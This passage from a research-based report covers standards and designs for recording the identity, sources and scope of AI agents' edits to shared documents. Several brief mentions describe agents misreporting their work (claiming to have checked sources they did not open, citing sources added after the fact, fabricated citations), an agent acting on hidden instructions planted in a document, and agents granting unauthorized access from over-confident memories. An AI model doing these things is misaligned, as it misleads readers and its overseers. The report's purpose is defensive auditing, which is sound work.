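In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project to demonstrate how existing standards could apply to agents (*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*). They wanted access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to a user and tie logged actions to the agent that performed them. They also proposed tracking where prompts and input data came from, which is closer to provenance than to access control.

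The paper invited comment on several unsettled questions: which facts are essential to an agent's identity, whether those facts should be fixed or change with each task, and how agents could log their actions and intent in a way that others can verify. It limited the first effort to agents inside enterprises. According to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, NIST later decided to include consumer uses as well. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, said that standards are normally much more mature when the agency starts this kind of work. More respondents favoured adapting the existing standards than replacing them.

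On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalized its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Six weeks later it published ten principles for agent identity in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). Under these principles, which Biometric Update summarizes in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal and temporary. Its actions should be kept in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle.

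The demonstration has not yet produced results. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a notice for a conference talk on 10 November, still describes the project as planned, though the concept paper had drawn more than 600 responses.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, is developing several of the missing standards. Its Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) group deals with how running software identifies itself across different systems. A separate proposal, the Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, would let an application use proof of a person's sign-in to get access to another service. NIST's August post describes both as emerging and also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification for carrying the details of an authorization through a chain of people and agents.

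Forkast's *What is agent identity* (2026) reports that nobody had ratified a single standard for agent identity by the middle of the year. South and colleagues warn that if vendors build their own systems in the meantime, developers will have to integrate each one separately, and each will have its own security risks. In a shared workspace, Ana's agent and Ben's agent could then identify themselves differently in the same version history.

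### W3C PROV

An access token identifies who is asking to edit a document, but it doesn't record which sentence an agent changed or which source document it used. PROV, the provenance model that Moreau and Missier set out for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), provides terms for describing both.

PROV describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing, such as a memo or one version of a sentence. An activity, such as an edit, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. PROV defines agents broadly enough to include both Ben and his software.

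The pilot example needs about eight statements, here in a slightly simplified form of PROV's notation:

| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| used(edit, memo) | The edit used the memo |
| used(edit, sentence18) | The edit used the old sentence |
| wasGeneratedBy(sentence11, edit) | The edit produced the new sentence |
| wasDerivedFrom(sentence11, memo) | The new sentence draws on the memo |
| wasDerivedFrom(sentence11, sentence18, type=Revision) | The new sentence is a revision of the old one |
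| wasDerivedFrom(sentence18, spreadsheet) | The old sentence drew on the spreadsheet |
| wasAttributedTo(sentence11, bensAgent) | Ben's agent bears responsibility for the new sentence |
| actedOnBehalfOf(bensAgent, ben, edit) | Ben's agent was acting for Ben in this edit |

Each relation runs from a later thing to an earlier one, or from an agent to whoever it acted for. A program can therefore start at "11 percent" and follow the links back to the memo and to Ben. If somebody corrects the memo, the program can follow the links in reverse to find every sentence that draws on it, provided the agents declared those links.

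PROV can also record the instruction. A statement that associates an agent with an activity can name a plan, meaning the steps the agent intended to follow, and Ben's request could serve as the plan for this edit. PROV has no dedicated fields for the model, its version or its permissions, but designers can add them as attributes.

Designers must also decide how much text counts as one entity. If the entity is the whole report, PROV can be used to record that the report derives from a memo and a spreadsheet, but that doesn't help a reader who doubts one number. If every number is an entity, the provenance may grow longer than the report, and the software has to keep track of each number as people move and rewrite the text around it.

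Xexéo (2026), in *A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production*, points out that PROV also does not distinguish between correcting spelling, generating a paragraph in conversation, and human review. PROV treats all three as activities unless a designer creates separate names for them.

Disagreement is harder to express because PROV has no relation meaning "disputes". The relations in the table present "18 percent" as an earlier version of "11 percent", so a reader would reasonably conclude that the second figure had replaced the first. A designer could define a "disputes" relation, but other PROV software would treat it as an unknown label.

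The missing third site raises a similar problem, because PROV describes things that happened and the edit did not use that site's data. The designer could record the failed attempt to open the folder as a separate activity, with a custom attribute marking the failure.

Finally, PROV doesn't authenticate anything. Anyone who can write to the record could attribute the new sentence to Ana. Proving who made a statement requires a signature, which has to come from another system.

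### C2PA manifests

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry body whose specification describes how software builds a signed provenance record, called a manifest, and attaches it to a file. The specification is best known for its use with photographs and video.

1. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file. One might list the actions performed on it, such as creating or editing, and another might list its "ingredients", the earlier files that went into it.
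2. It computes a hash of the content and adds this as another assertion, which ties the manifest to that exact content.
3. It collects hashes of all the assertions in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a private key and attaches a certificate identifying the signer.

To validate the file, another program checks the signature and recomputes the hashes. If somebody has changed the content or an assertion, the hashes won't match.

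The signer is usually the software or device that produced the file, not the person using it. A valid signature on the pilot report might therefore identify the maker of the editing software. Ben's name could appear in an assertion, but the signature would show only that the signing software had included it.

Image formats and PDF have places to store metadata, but a plain text file contains only its characters. C2PA's method for unstructured text therefore converts the manifest into invisible Unicode characters and adds them to the visible text. The manifest can also be stored separately, but then the reader's software needs a way to find it.

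If Ana changes "11 percent" to "12 percent" in a signed text, the hash no longer matches. The validator can report that the text changed after it was signed, but the hash alone can't show which words changed or whether the change was a correction or a forgery. An editor that supports C2PA would list the signed version as an ingredient, record the edit and sign a new manifest for the result.

Copying can also break the link. If Ana copies only the sentence about processing time, she will probably miss the invisible characters, and the copy will have no manifest. If her selection includes them, the copied manifest won't match the shorter text. Some programs remove unusual characters when pasting, and retyping always loses them. A missing manifest therefore doesn't show that a person wrote the text or that the original was unsigned.

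When content has lost its manifest, C2PA's soft bindings, such as watermarks and fingerprints, can help software find the manifest again. A fingerprint is weaker evidence than a hash because it may match similar content as well as identical content. A match between short factual sentences is especially weak evidence of a common source, since two people could independently write "the pilot cut processing time by 11 percent".

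These properties make C2PA a better fit for a published report than for the draft Ana and Ben are still editing. A live document changes with every keystroke, and each change would require a new signature. A workspace could sign each saved revision instead, but it would still need its own version history to show what had changed.

### Nanopublications

A nanopublication is a single claim published together with its origin. It has three parts, each a small set of structured statements: the assertion, its provenance, and information about the publication, such as its author and date. Researchers developed the format so that programs could search and combine scientific findings, such as a link between a gene and a disease.

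Ana's agent could publish a nanopublication asserting an 18 percent cut from January to June, with the spreadsheet as its source. Ben's agent could publish another asserting an 11 percent cut over the year, with the memo as its source. Both would remain available because publishing the second doesn't alter the first.

A nanopublication's address can include a hash of its content, so anyone who follows the address can check that the content hasn't changed. To correct a claim, its author publishes a new nanopublication that supersedes or retracts the old one. Someone else who disagrees can publish one that cites and disputes the claim. This distinguishes superseded claims from contested ones more clearly than PROV's basic relations do.

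Nanopublications take extra work because somebody has to turn prose into structured statements. "The pilot cut processing time by 11 percent" converts fairly easily, though the period and the sites covered would have to become explicit fields. A paragraph arguing that the gain probably faded because staff lost interest would be much harder to convert, and the structured version might drop the "probably". A workspace could reserve nanopublications for the few claims that people are likely to reuse or dispute.

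### Agent Trace

Agent Trace is a proposed format for recording which parts of a codebase came from AI. Cursor, which makes a coding agent, published it as an open draft. Each record identifies a revision, the tool and the affected files. For ranges of lines, it labels the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also name the model and link to the conversation that produced the code.

The format relies on version control for the history of the text. To find out where a line came from, a program runs a command such as Git's "blame" to identify the revision, then looks for a trace record attached to that revision. Records can include a hash of the lines, which helps programs find code that has moved.

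Ana and Ben could use the same format if they kept their report as text files in Git, but a line is an awkward unit for prose. Many writers keep each paragraph on a single line, so when Ben's agent changed one number, a simple trace could attribute the whole paragraph to AI. Putting each sentence on its own line would reduce the problem.

The linked conversation might show what Ben asked for and which files he supplied, but Ana may not have permission to open it, and Ben or the provider may delete it. Agent Trace also has no standard field for recording that the figure came from the memo. Its draft excludes legal ownership and judgements about whether AI contributions are good or bad.

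### Describing what the AI did to a passage

Agent Trace can state that AI contributed to a line but not whether it fixed a comma or supplied the argument. Xexéo's proposal of April 2026 is for this sort of description. It rates a passage, section or document on several scales, which Xexéo calls facets. The basic version has three:

| Facet | Lowest level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Form: what happened to existing wording | F0, no modification | F4, restructuring of the whole text |
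| Generation: how the text came into existence | G0, written by a person | G5, produced by a structured multi-step pipeline |
| Evaluation: who checked it | E0, no revision | E4, multi-stage or independent validation |

The extended version adds three scales: Intent, from no stated purpose up to help with ideas and argument; Control, from full human control to a largely autonomous pipeline; and Traceability, from no record to independently verifiable provenance. Using separate scales avoids assuming, for example, that AI-generated text has had no human review or that polished text has been reviewed by a person.

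If Ben asked his agent to update the figure and accepted the result unread, the sentence might be labeled G2 (text from a simple prompt) and E0 (no revision). If he then compared it with the memo, E0 would become E3 (full human review). A reader would find that change more useful than a general statement that AI helped with the report, though E3 still wouldn't show whether Ben had checked the right row.

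Xexéo rates the proposal's own text as F4 (global restructuring), G4 (produced in an iterative conversation with AI) and E3 (full human review). This example illustrates the ratings but is not evidence that two people would rate a passage the same way. Xexéo acknowledges that more scales can produce inconsistency, fatigue and false precision, and suggests the basic version for ordinary use.

Software could fill in some ratings from its logs, but it couldn't reliably infer who shaped an idea. In *Who Shaped What* (Sahni, Dierk and colleagues, 2026), 20 people edited images with AI, and the recorded activity did not consistently match the contributions they described.

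### What a signature proves

A common objection to signed provenance is that, like any identity record, it shows who made a statement but not whether the statement is true. If Ben's agent signed a figure from the wrong row of the memo, every hash would still match.

The objection is correct and could go further. A signature shows that somebody used a particular key, so if an attacker signs with a stolen key, the signature doesn't even identify the right signer. An agent can also sign under its own key after reading a document with hidden instructions that alter its behaviour. The signature is then genuine, but the edit isn't what Ben wanted.

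C2PA's stated principles exclude judging whether provenance is good or bad. Its validation checks only whether provenance statements belong to the content, are correctly formed and haven't been tampered with. PROV defines provenance as information that people can use to assess quality, reliability or trustworthiness, which leaves the assessment to them. Xexéo warns against confusing traceability with truthfulness, but argues that a traceable process is still worth having because people can evaluate, audit and contest it.

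That is a fair reply as long as somebody checks the source. If the record includes the memo's hash, signed provenance lets Ana confirm that the memo she opens is the version the agent cited. She can then find the wrong row in a minute or two instead of searching for the source. But readers who treat a valid signature as a sign of accuracy could become less likely to open the memo.

### Which records each standard can express

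A workspace would need to combine several of these standards. OAuth can establish which agent is connecting and for whom, PROV can link the sentence to its source, and C2PA can protect a published copy. In the table below, "custom" means a designer can add the information, but the standard doesn't define a common way to express it, so other software may not understand it. Most of the gaps concern contradictions and observational limits.

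| Standard | Identity | Change history | Claim sources | Contradictions | Observational limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth delegation | Agent and principal | No | No | No | Permissions only |
| PROV | Agent and principal, without proof | Links between versions | Yes | Custom | Custom |
| C2PA | Signer, with proof | Actions and earlier files | Source files, as ingredients | Custom | Custom |
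| Nanopublications | Author, often with a signature | Replacements and retractions | Yes | Yes, by citing the disputed claim | Custom |
| Agent Trace | Tool and model | Line ranges, with the text in version control | Link to the conversation | No | No |
| Faceted proposal | AI tools and degree of human control | Kind of change | No | No | No |

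## Recording sources and the limits of what was seen

None of these standards defines a common way to record that Ana's 18 percent is based on only two of three sites. A workspace can store this in a claim record, which is structured data attached to a single statement.

### A claim record for the 18 percent figure

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact statement | "The pilot cut processing time by 18 percent." |
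| Source and passage | Pilot spreadsheet, "Summary" sheet, cell F14 |
| Retrieved | 14 January, 10:42 |
| Source version | Revision 31, with a hash of the file |
| Relation | Partly supports |
| Checked by | Ana's agent; no person yet |
| Scope | January to June, first two sites |
| Not seen | Third site's folder: access denied |

The record quotes the exact statement because a check applies only to the words that somebody checked. If Ben later changes "cut" to "will cut", the workspace should clear the "relation" and "checked by" fields.

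The retrieval date shows how old the information is, and the hash of the source version shows whether the file has changed since. Neither lets a reader recover the old contents, so the workspace should also keep a copy where it has permission to.

The relation is "partly supports" because the spreadsheet contains the figure but covers less than the sentence claims. If Ana added "from January to June at the first two sites" to the sentence, the relation would become "supports".

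Benchmarks for AI-written research reports classify the relation between a claim and its source differently. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each citation as full support, partial support or no support. A source that never mentions the claim therefore gets the same score as one that contradicts it, although Ana would look for another source in the first case and reconsider her claim in the second. *CompareDR* (2026) has a separate "contradicted" category, and its instructions to an AI judge say that different operating conditions do not establish a contradiction. By that rule, Ben's memo does not contradict the spreadsheet, because the two cover different periods.

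The "checked by" field should distinguish people from agents, because an agent that misread a row could easily misread it again when checking its own work. *Human–AI collaboration process*, a short policy for a research manuscript, labels claims "ai-confirmed" or "human-confirmed", and only the human author decides when a claim moves from one label to the other.

*Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, suggests one more field, the origin of each item. Its categories include documents, dialogue, manual entry and inference. The two pilot figures imply a 4 percent cut for the second half of the year. That cut would be recorded as an inference, with both figures as its evidence.

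### Sources read and citations added afterwards

An agent can read a spreadsheet and then write "18 percent". It can also write the figure from an old note or from its model's training, and then search for a page that seems to agree. The sentence and its citation could look identical in both cases. A citation added later may still support the claim, but it doesn't show where the claim came from, and an agent looking for agreement may pass over sources that disagree. The record should therefore show whether the agent opened the source before or after it wrote the sentence.

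Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, makes part of this distinction by labelling claims it generates without relevant passages as "LLM memory". *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) found that for half of the queries, the report cited more references than the search had found relevant publications. The counts don't show where the extra references came from, but software could flag such a mismatch automatically.

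Sources also get lost when several agents produce a report together. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compared sentences with the material that the agent writing them had received. Their method asks the following questions in order and stops at the first failure:

1. Does the agent's input support the sentence? If not, the sentence is a hallucination.
2. Does the input still support it after removing everything that had no citation? If not, the agent relied on uncited input.
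3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, it is uncited output.
4. Do its citations cover the input it needed? If not, they are insufficient.

In AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source research system, 84.7 percent of the errors in final reports began with the orchestrator, the agent that assembles the report. About 31 percent of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations. The rest were citation mistakes, in which the agent had received material that supported the sentence but did not cite it correctly. These shares are approximate because they come from an automated method that chose the same label as human annotators for 76 percent of 50 sentences.

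Across the three systems tested, agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, with errors in about 1 to 15 percent of sentences. When AI-Q summarized all the documents from a search together, 62 percent of sentences had mistakes. This is a reason to create the claim record while the agent is reading a single source, before other agents combine its notes.

### How often AI citations support their claims

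*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to public AI search and research systems. An AI judge compared each statement with each source the system listed. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supports the statement. A correct citation is possible wherever a listed source supports a statement, and thoroughness is the share of these possible citations that the answer includes. For example, an answer with seven citations, four of them correct, and ten possible correct citations has an accuracy of 4/7 and a thoroughness of 4/10.

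The results from August 2025 varied widely:

| System | Citation accuracy | Thoroughness | Relevant statements that no listed source supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 83.5% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 13.2% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 9.1% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 27.1% | 53.6% |
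| GPT-5 web search | 31.4% | 17.9% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's accuracy as 40.3 percent, which conflicts with its own table.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 130 questions. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a relevant page. But the page supported the specific facts in only 39 to 77 percent of cases. A reader who clicks a link and sees a page on the right topic has learned little about whether it supports the cited facts.

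As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150 and the models searched more, factual support for their citations fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that 3 to 13 percent of cited web addresses were fabricated. It also gives much higher support rates from an earlier benchmark, ranging from 78 percent for OpenAI Deep Research to 94 percent for Claude with search.

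These percentages are hard to compare because the tests count differently. Onweller and colleagues fail a citation if the facts are contradicted, absent or uncertain, and they apply a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues leave out pages they could not retrieve, about 15 percent of the total. The judge in *AstaBench* (2025), a benchmark for scientific research agents, accepts a reference that gives only a title if the title looks relevant. The judges also make mistakes. In *DeepTRACE*, the AI judge's verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with human ones. All the models tested date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. Still, the failures are common enough that a workspace should leave the "relation" field blank until somebody has compared the sentence with its source.

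### A vocabulary for what was not seen

An observational limit is something that an editor could not see, did not open or did not check when making a claim. Five terms cover most cases:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not searched | The editor did not look | Nobody looked for staff surveys about the pilot |
| Searched, not found | A search returned nothing relevant | A search of the shared drive found no report from the third site |
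| Access denied | The source exists, but the editor could not open it | The third site's folder |
| Read in part | The editor received only some of the source | The first 200 rows of a 900-row spreadsheet |
| Out of date | The source has changed, or a newer one has replaced it | Somebody corrected the spreadsheet in February |

The terms need some detail to be useful. "Searched, not found" should include the query, the location and the date, because a search for "site 3" might miss a file called "Northern office". "Read in part" should specify which part. More than one term can apply to the same source.

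Citation evaluations are also limited by what the judge receives. Onweller and colleagues' relevance judge receives only 5,000 characters of each page, so it may reject a long page because the relevant passage was left out. *CompareDR* avoids a related error by using a separate status for insufficient material and instructing its judge not to treat failure to obtain a source as contradiction.

### "No evidence found" and "evidence of none"

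Suppose Ana's agent searches for complaints about the pilot and finds none. If it writes "there were no complaints" rather than "we found no complaints", it makes a claim about the pilot and not just about the search. That claim could be false even if the search went perfectly, for example because staff complained by phone.

Wikidata, the volunteer-run structured database alongside Wikipedia, has two markers for missing information. "No value" means that nothing belongs in the field, such as "child" for a monarch who had no children. "Unknown value" means that a value exists but nobody has identified it, such as the creator of an anonymous painting. If the field is absent, readers can't conclude anything, because editors may not have filled it in yet.

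Both of Wikidata's markers are claims about the world. The third site's change in processing time can be marked "unknown value", because the site ran the pilot and its processing time must have risen, fallen or stayed the same. But Ana's agent can't use either marker for complaints, because its search didn't establish whether there were any. It needs a third marker that means "searched, not found".

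How much a failed search tells the reader depends on how likely it was to succeed. Let p be the probability, before the search, that complaints exist, and let s be the probability that the search would find them if they did. If the search finds nothing, and assuming it never produces false matches, the probability that complaints exist becomes:

p(1 − s) / (1 − ps)

If p is 50 percent and the search would catch 90 percent of such cases, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If the search would catch only 20 percent, finding nothing lowers it to 44 percent. If the agent never searched, or the system refused it access, s is zero and the probability stays at 50 percent. If a workspace labels all of these "none found", readers can't tell fairly strong evidence from no evidence.

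### How permissions change a claim

Two agents can read the same page, make no mistakes and report different figures. Suppose a wiki page shows a table of results from the three sites but hides rows the reader has no permission to see. Ana's agent sees an 18 percent cut at each of the first two sites and reports an average of 18 percent. Carla manages the third site, so her agent also sees that site's cut of 6 percent and reports an average of 14 percent.

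If two agents make conflicting claims and both records cite "results page, revision 12", the conflict looks like an error by one of the agents, even if they received different text. Each record should therefore identify the text its agent received, for example by including a hash of that text as well as a hash of the stored page.

Recording what an agent couldn't see can itself reveal a secret. A reader who sees the entry "access denied: third-site redundancies" can guess that jobs may be cut at a third site, even if they can't open the file. The workspace could show that reader "one source withheld" and keep the full entry for people with permission to see it.

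### MAP-Graph

Restrictions also have to carry over to anything that agents write from a restricted source. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, describe a shared memory that does this by recording the parents of each entry. They define a memory entry as a tuple:

m = (id, c, o, v, d, ℓ, η)

Here id is the entry's identifier, c is its content, o is the agent that owns it, and v is its visibility. The field d lists the sources and earlier memories that the entry came from, ℓ is an optional trust label, and η holds other metadata.

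When an agent writes a memory, the software fills d with the memories the agent retrieved and the sources it could see at that step. Normally, only agents with permission to read all of these parent memories and sources can read the new entry. A summary of an open memo and a restricted spreadsheet would therefore be restricted too.

When another agent searches the memory, the software first removes entries that agent isn't allowed to read. For each remaining entry, it follows d to the parents, their parents, and so on back to the original sources. It uses what it finds to calculate a trust score between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by how closely the entry matches the query, and returns the five best results.

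The trust score is the product of several factors. Suppose an agent takes a note from the spreadsheet and another agent summarizes the note. With a source trust of 0.80, a factor of 0.87 for summarizing and the default of 0.95 for the writer's reliability, the summary scores about 0.66, not counting any bonus for highly trusted ancestors. An untrusted ancestor multiplies the score by 0.25, and a revoked one by 0.15. If the spreadsheet's owner revoked access to it, the summary's score would drop to about 0.10.

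When an agent proposes to act, the software runs a final check. It requires a score of at least 0.30 for an answer, 0.60 for most other actions and 0.85 for high-risk ones, and it blocks any high-risk action that relies on a memory with a private, untrusted or revoked ancestor. The software marks such memories as affected and keeps their links instead of deleting them, so an auditor can still find what people or agents derived from the spreadsheet.

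Wang and colleagues tested the system on 2,700 synthetic tasks:

| Version | Task success | Exactly correct decision | Unsafe actions | Unauthorized reads that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 95.0% | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Labels on each entry, no tracing of parents | 74.7% | 46.4% | 20.8% | 43.1% |
| No final check | 69.4% | 42.6% | 27.0% | 0% |
| No permission filter | 96.0% | 78.6% | 0.04% | 100% |

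The last column gives the share of observed attempts that succeeded. Removing the permission filter improved the other three results because the agents had more information, but it also let every unauthorized read succeed. A test that measured only final actions would not have detected those reads.

The 95 percent success rate is generous because any safe intervention counted as a success when the system should not have allowed an action. For example, a task counted even if the system only asked for another check when it should have blocked the action. Wang and colleagues ran each version once, using templated tasks that already labelled sources as private, untrusted or revoked. The results therefore show that following parent links helps enforce known restrictions, but not whether a system could identify a bad source.

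MAP-Graph also depends on complete links. If an entry has no recorded source, the software assigns a default source trust of 0.80 and applies no penalty for bad ancestors. If a summary lost its link to the revoked spreadsheet, its score could therefore go back up from 0.10 to about 0.66. A safer default would be to flag entries with missing lineage for another check.

### How consolidation loses sources and scope

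Agents often consolidate their memories, merging or summarizing old entries to save space. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, concludes that designers optimize consolidation for retrieval quality and storage use. A summary can score well on recall tests even if it drops the sources an auditor would need. The conclusion about designers' priorities is a judgement, and the survey doesn't report how often sources are lost.

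*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a real product that rebuilt metadata from a fixed list of fields when it merged entries, silently dropping everything else. The lost fields included a count of the evidence supporting each lesson and a tag that another team relied on. The developers now run an automated test to check that total support is the same before and after a merge. A workspace could apply a similar test to source links.

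Scope can disappear in the same way. Suppose Ana's agent stores "18 percent from January to June at the first two sites", and a later summary shortens this to "the pilot cut processing time by 18 percent". The summary extends a true statement about part of the pilot to all of it, which nobody has checked. If Carla's agent then searches the memory for how the pilot went at the third site, it will find an answer based on no data from that site.

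Consolidation can also remove doubt. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, a casual, hedged remark that a user called Alice had been promoted to administrator. Both stored it as an unqualified fact in every trial, and agents that relied on it gave her access she should not have had. A store that kept the original wording preserved the hedge.

Kwon also varied the wording of the memory. When it stated that Alice was an administrator, agents on all five models wrongly granted 81 percent of requests. Adding "probably" cut this to between 0 and 40 percent, depending on the model. Attributing the statement to a user without hedging it made a clear difference on only one of the five. The scenarios were small and artificial, but the result suggests agents may ignore doubts recorded only in a source field. A workspace should therefore keep important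 limits, such as "at the first two sites", in the sentence itself as well as in the claim record.

When Kwon gave agents on three models an accurate staff directory to check against, they made no wrong grants. The directory was always right, so the test doesn't show what would happen if both sources were wrong.

### What the system can record without asking the agent

An agent's own list of what it didn't check is useful but unreliable. A search tool may hide files that the agent has no permission to open, so the agent reports "not found" instead of "access denied". A tool may cut off a long file without warning. The agent may have dropped earlier steps from its working context, or may write that it checked three sites when it opened two. Even an agent that notices a mismatch may not report it.

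The software that runs the tools can record many of these limits itself. MAP-Graph, for example, builds its records from observable events and logs the entries that its permission filter removed, which the agent never sees. The claim record's fields divide as follows:

| Field | What the system can record | What needs a person's or agent's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Exact statement | The words in each revision | Whether a rewording changes the meaning |
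| Source and passage | Files opened and text returned, with times | Which passage the claim rests on |
| Retrieval date and source version | The time and a hash | Nothing |
| Relation | Nothing reliable | Whether the source supports the claim |
| Checked by | Who approved it, and whether they opened the source | Whether they compared the two carefully |
| Scope | Dates and sites, if the source labels them | What the sentence covers |
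| Not seen | Refusals, cut-off files, empty searches and later changes | Which other sources mattered |

The system can record that it sent all 900 rows of a spreadsheet to the agent, but not whether the model used row 850.

"Not searched" is the hardest limit to record automatically. An unopened file matters only if it was relevant, so the workspace needs a list of expected sources to compare with the log. For the pilot report, someone could list the three sites before either agent starts, and the software could then add "third site: not opened" to any claim about the whole pilot.

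## Keeping contradictions and disagreement visible

A claim record describes one statement. When two editors answer the same question differently, the workspace has to keep both answers, but many data structures can store only one.

### Two values in one field

Suppose the workspace stores the cut in processing time in a single field, which starts out empty. Ana's agent sets it to 18 on one copy of the report while Ben's agent sets it to 11 on another, and then the copies synchronize. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (2018), an overview of the data structures behind many live editors, describes two ways to decide what the field now contains. A last-writer-wins register keeps the latest value, usually judged by timestamp, and drops the other. A multi-value register keeps all values written concurrently, meaning by writers who had not yet received each other's writes. If O is the set of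 all writes, a multi-value register returns:

{ v : wr(v) ∈ O, and no wr(u) ∈ O has wr(v) ≺ wr(u) }

Here wr(v) is a write of the value v, and wr(v) ≺ wr(u) means that the copy where somebody wrote u had already received v.

| What happens | Last-writer-wins | Multi-value |
|---|---|---|
| The agents write 18 and then 11, neither having received the other's value | 11 | 18 and 11 |
| Ben's agent receives 18, then writes 11 | 11 | 11 |
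| Ana receives both 18 and 11, then writes 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Ana and Ben both receive 18 and 11, then Ben writes 11 again and Ana writes 12 at about the same time | 12 | 11 and 12 |

In the pilot report, Ben's agent changed a figure that was already there, so even a multi-value register would have kept only 11. These registers detect when two people write without knowing about each other's work, but not when somebody reads a value and disagrees with it.

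Last-writer-wins is still the riskier choice. *Semantic Conflict Model for Collaborative Data Structures* (2026) notes that programmers regard last-writer-wins registers as conflict-free although they silently overwrite values. *A Conflict-Free Replicated JSON Datatype* (2016) rejects the method because it loses users' input. The databases Dynamo and CouchDB keep all the concurrent values and let the application choose between them. However, *Eventually Consistent Register Revisited* (2015) points out that resolving one conflict can then cause another, as when Ana and Ben both try to settle the figure.

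The same loss is harder to see in prose, because a report has no field called "cut in processing time". If both agents fill in a blank before the word "percent", a text CRDT keeps every character and produces "1811 percent" or "1118 percent". Whoever corrects this will probably delete one number, and the sentence will then show no sign of the disagreement. If the two figures are in different paragraphs, both survive, but nothing links them. Ana could write "sources give 18 and 11 percent", but an agent that Ben later asks to shorten the paragraph might keep only one figure.

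### When two figures conflict

Two figures can differ without contradicting each other. *TOKI* (Wang, 2026), a design for agents' long-term memory, treats two facts as contradictory if they concern the same subject and property, give different values, and apply to overlapping periods. For example, records listing Alice's medication as penicillin and as amoxicillin contradict each other if both cover the same week.

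Under Wang's rule, a cut of 18 percent for January to June contradicts a cut of 11 percent for the full year because the periods overlap, even though both figures can be true. The rule suits facts that hold at every moment of a period, such as which drug a patient takes. A percentage cut describes a period as a whole, so the figure for a year can differ from the figures for its parts.

The workspace can avoid this false alarm by making the period part of the property. "Cut from January to June" and "cut over the full year" are then separate properties with one value each. If another source gave 25 percent for January to June at the same sites, it would contradict Ana's figure.

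### Issues, positions and arguments

In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed a way of recording disputes called the Issue-Based Information System, or IBIS. An issue is a question, a position is a possible answer to it, and an argument supports or opposes a position. A first map of the pilot dispute might look like this:

- **Issue:** By how much did the pilot cut processing time?
  - **Position:** 18 percent.
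    - For: the spreadsheet gives this figure.
    - Against: the spreadsheet stops in June.
  - **Position:** 11 percent.
    - For: the memo covers the full year.
    - Against: nobody has checked the third site's data.

The argument against 18 shows that the question is badly worded. If Ana splits it into one question about the first half and another about the full year, each has a single answer and the conflict disappears. The harder question of whether to extend the pilot remains. Ben could argue for extending it because of the 11 percent cut over the full year, and Ana could argue against it because the gain had mostly faded by the second half.

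A map like this records people's reasons as well as their answers. But somebody has to break the prose into issues and positions, and update the map whenever the prose changes. A busy team might well stop doing this after a few weeks.

*Human–AI collaboration process* describes a lighter approach for when an agent and a person disagree about a fact. Each records a position with a quoted source. Both positions go into the manuscript as one hedged sentence, and into a database as two claims joined by a "contradicts" link. Readers can then see the dispute in the text, and software can find it in the database. This is one project's rule, and there are no results showing how well it works.

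### Two sets of assumptions that cannot be joined

An issue map doesn't show what else would change if the memo turned out to be wrong. Truth maintenance systems, a technique from classical AI, record which conclusions depend on which premises. *PACMI* (2026) describes one type that updates a conclusion's status when the conclusion loses its support. Another type, assumption-based truth maintenance, labels each conclusion with the sets of assumptions that support it, so incompatible views can coexist.

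The report's sentence, "The pilot cut processing time by __ percent", depends on what period it refers to. The relevant assumptions are:

- **S:** the spreadsheet is correct.
- **M:** the memo is correct.
- **H:** the sentence refers to January to June.
- **Y:** the sentence refers to the full year.
- **E:** before the pilot, processing took equally long in each half of the year, and both sources cover the same sites.

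| Conclusion | Assumptions it needs |
|---|---|
| The sentence should give 18 percent | S, H |
| The sentence should give 11 percent | M, Y |
| The cut from July to December was about 4 percent | S, M, E |

The sentence can't refer to both periods, so the system records H and Y as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that can't both be true, and never joins {S, H} with {M, Y}. An agent that respected these labels could not blend the two figures into "about 15 percent", because no permitted set of assumptions supports that number.

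The 4 percent figure doesn't depend on H or Y, so it holds whichever period the sentence refers to. If somebody withdraws the memo, the 11 and the 4 lose their support, but the 18 is still supported. The system could also flag a sentence two pages later saying that the gain had faded, if somebody had recorded that that sentence depended on the 4.

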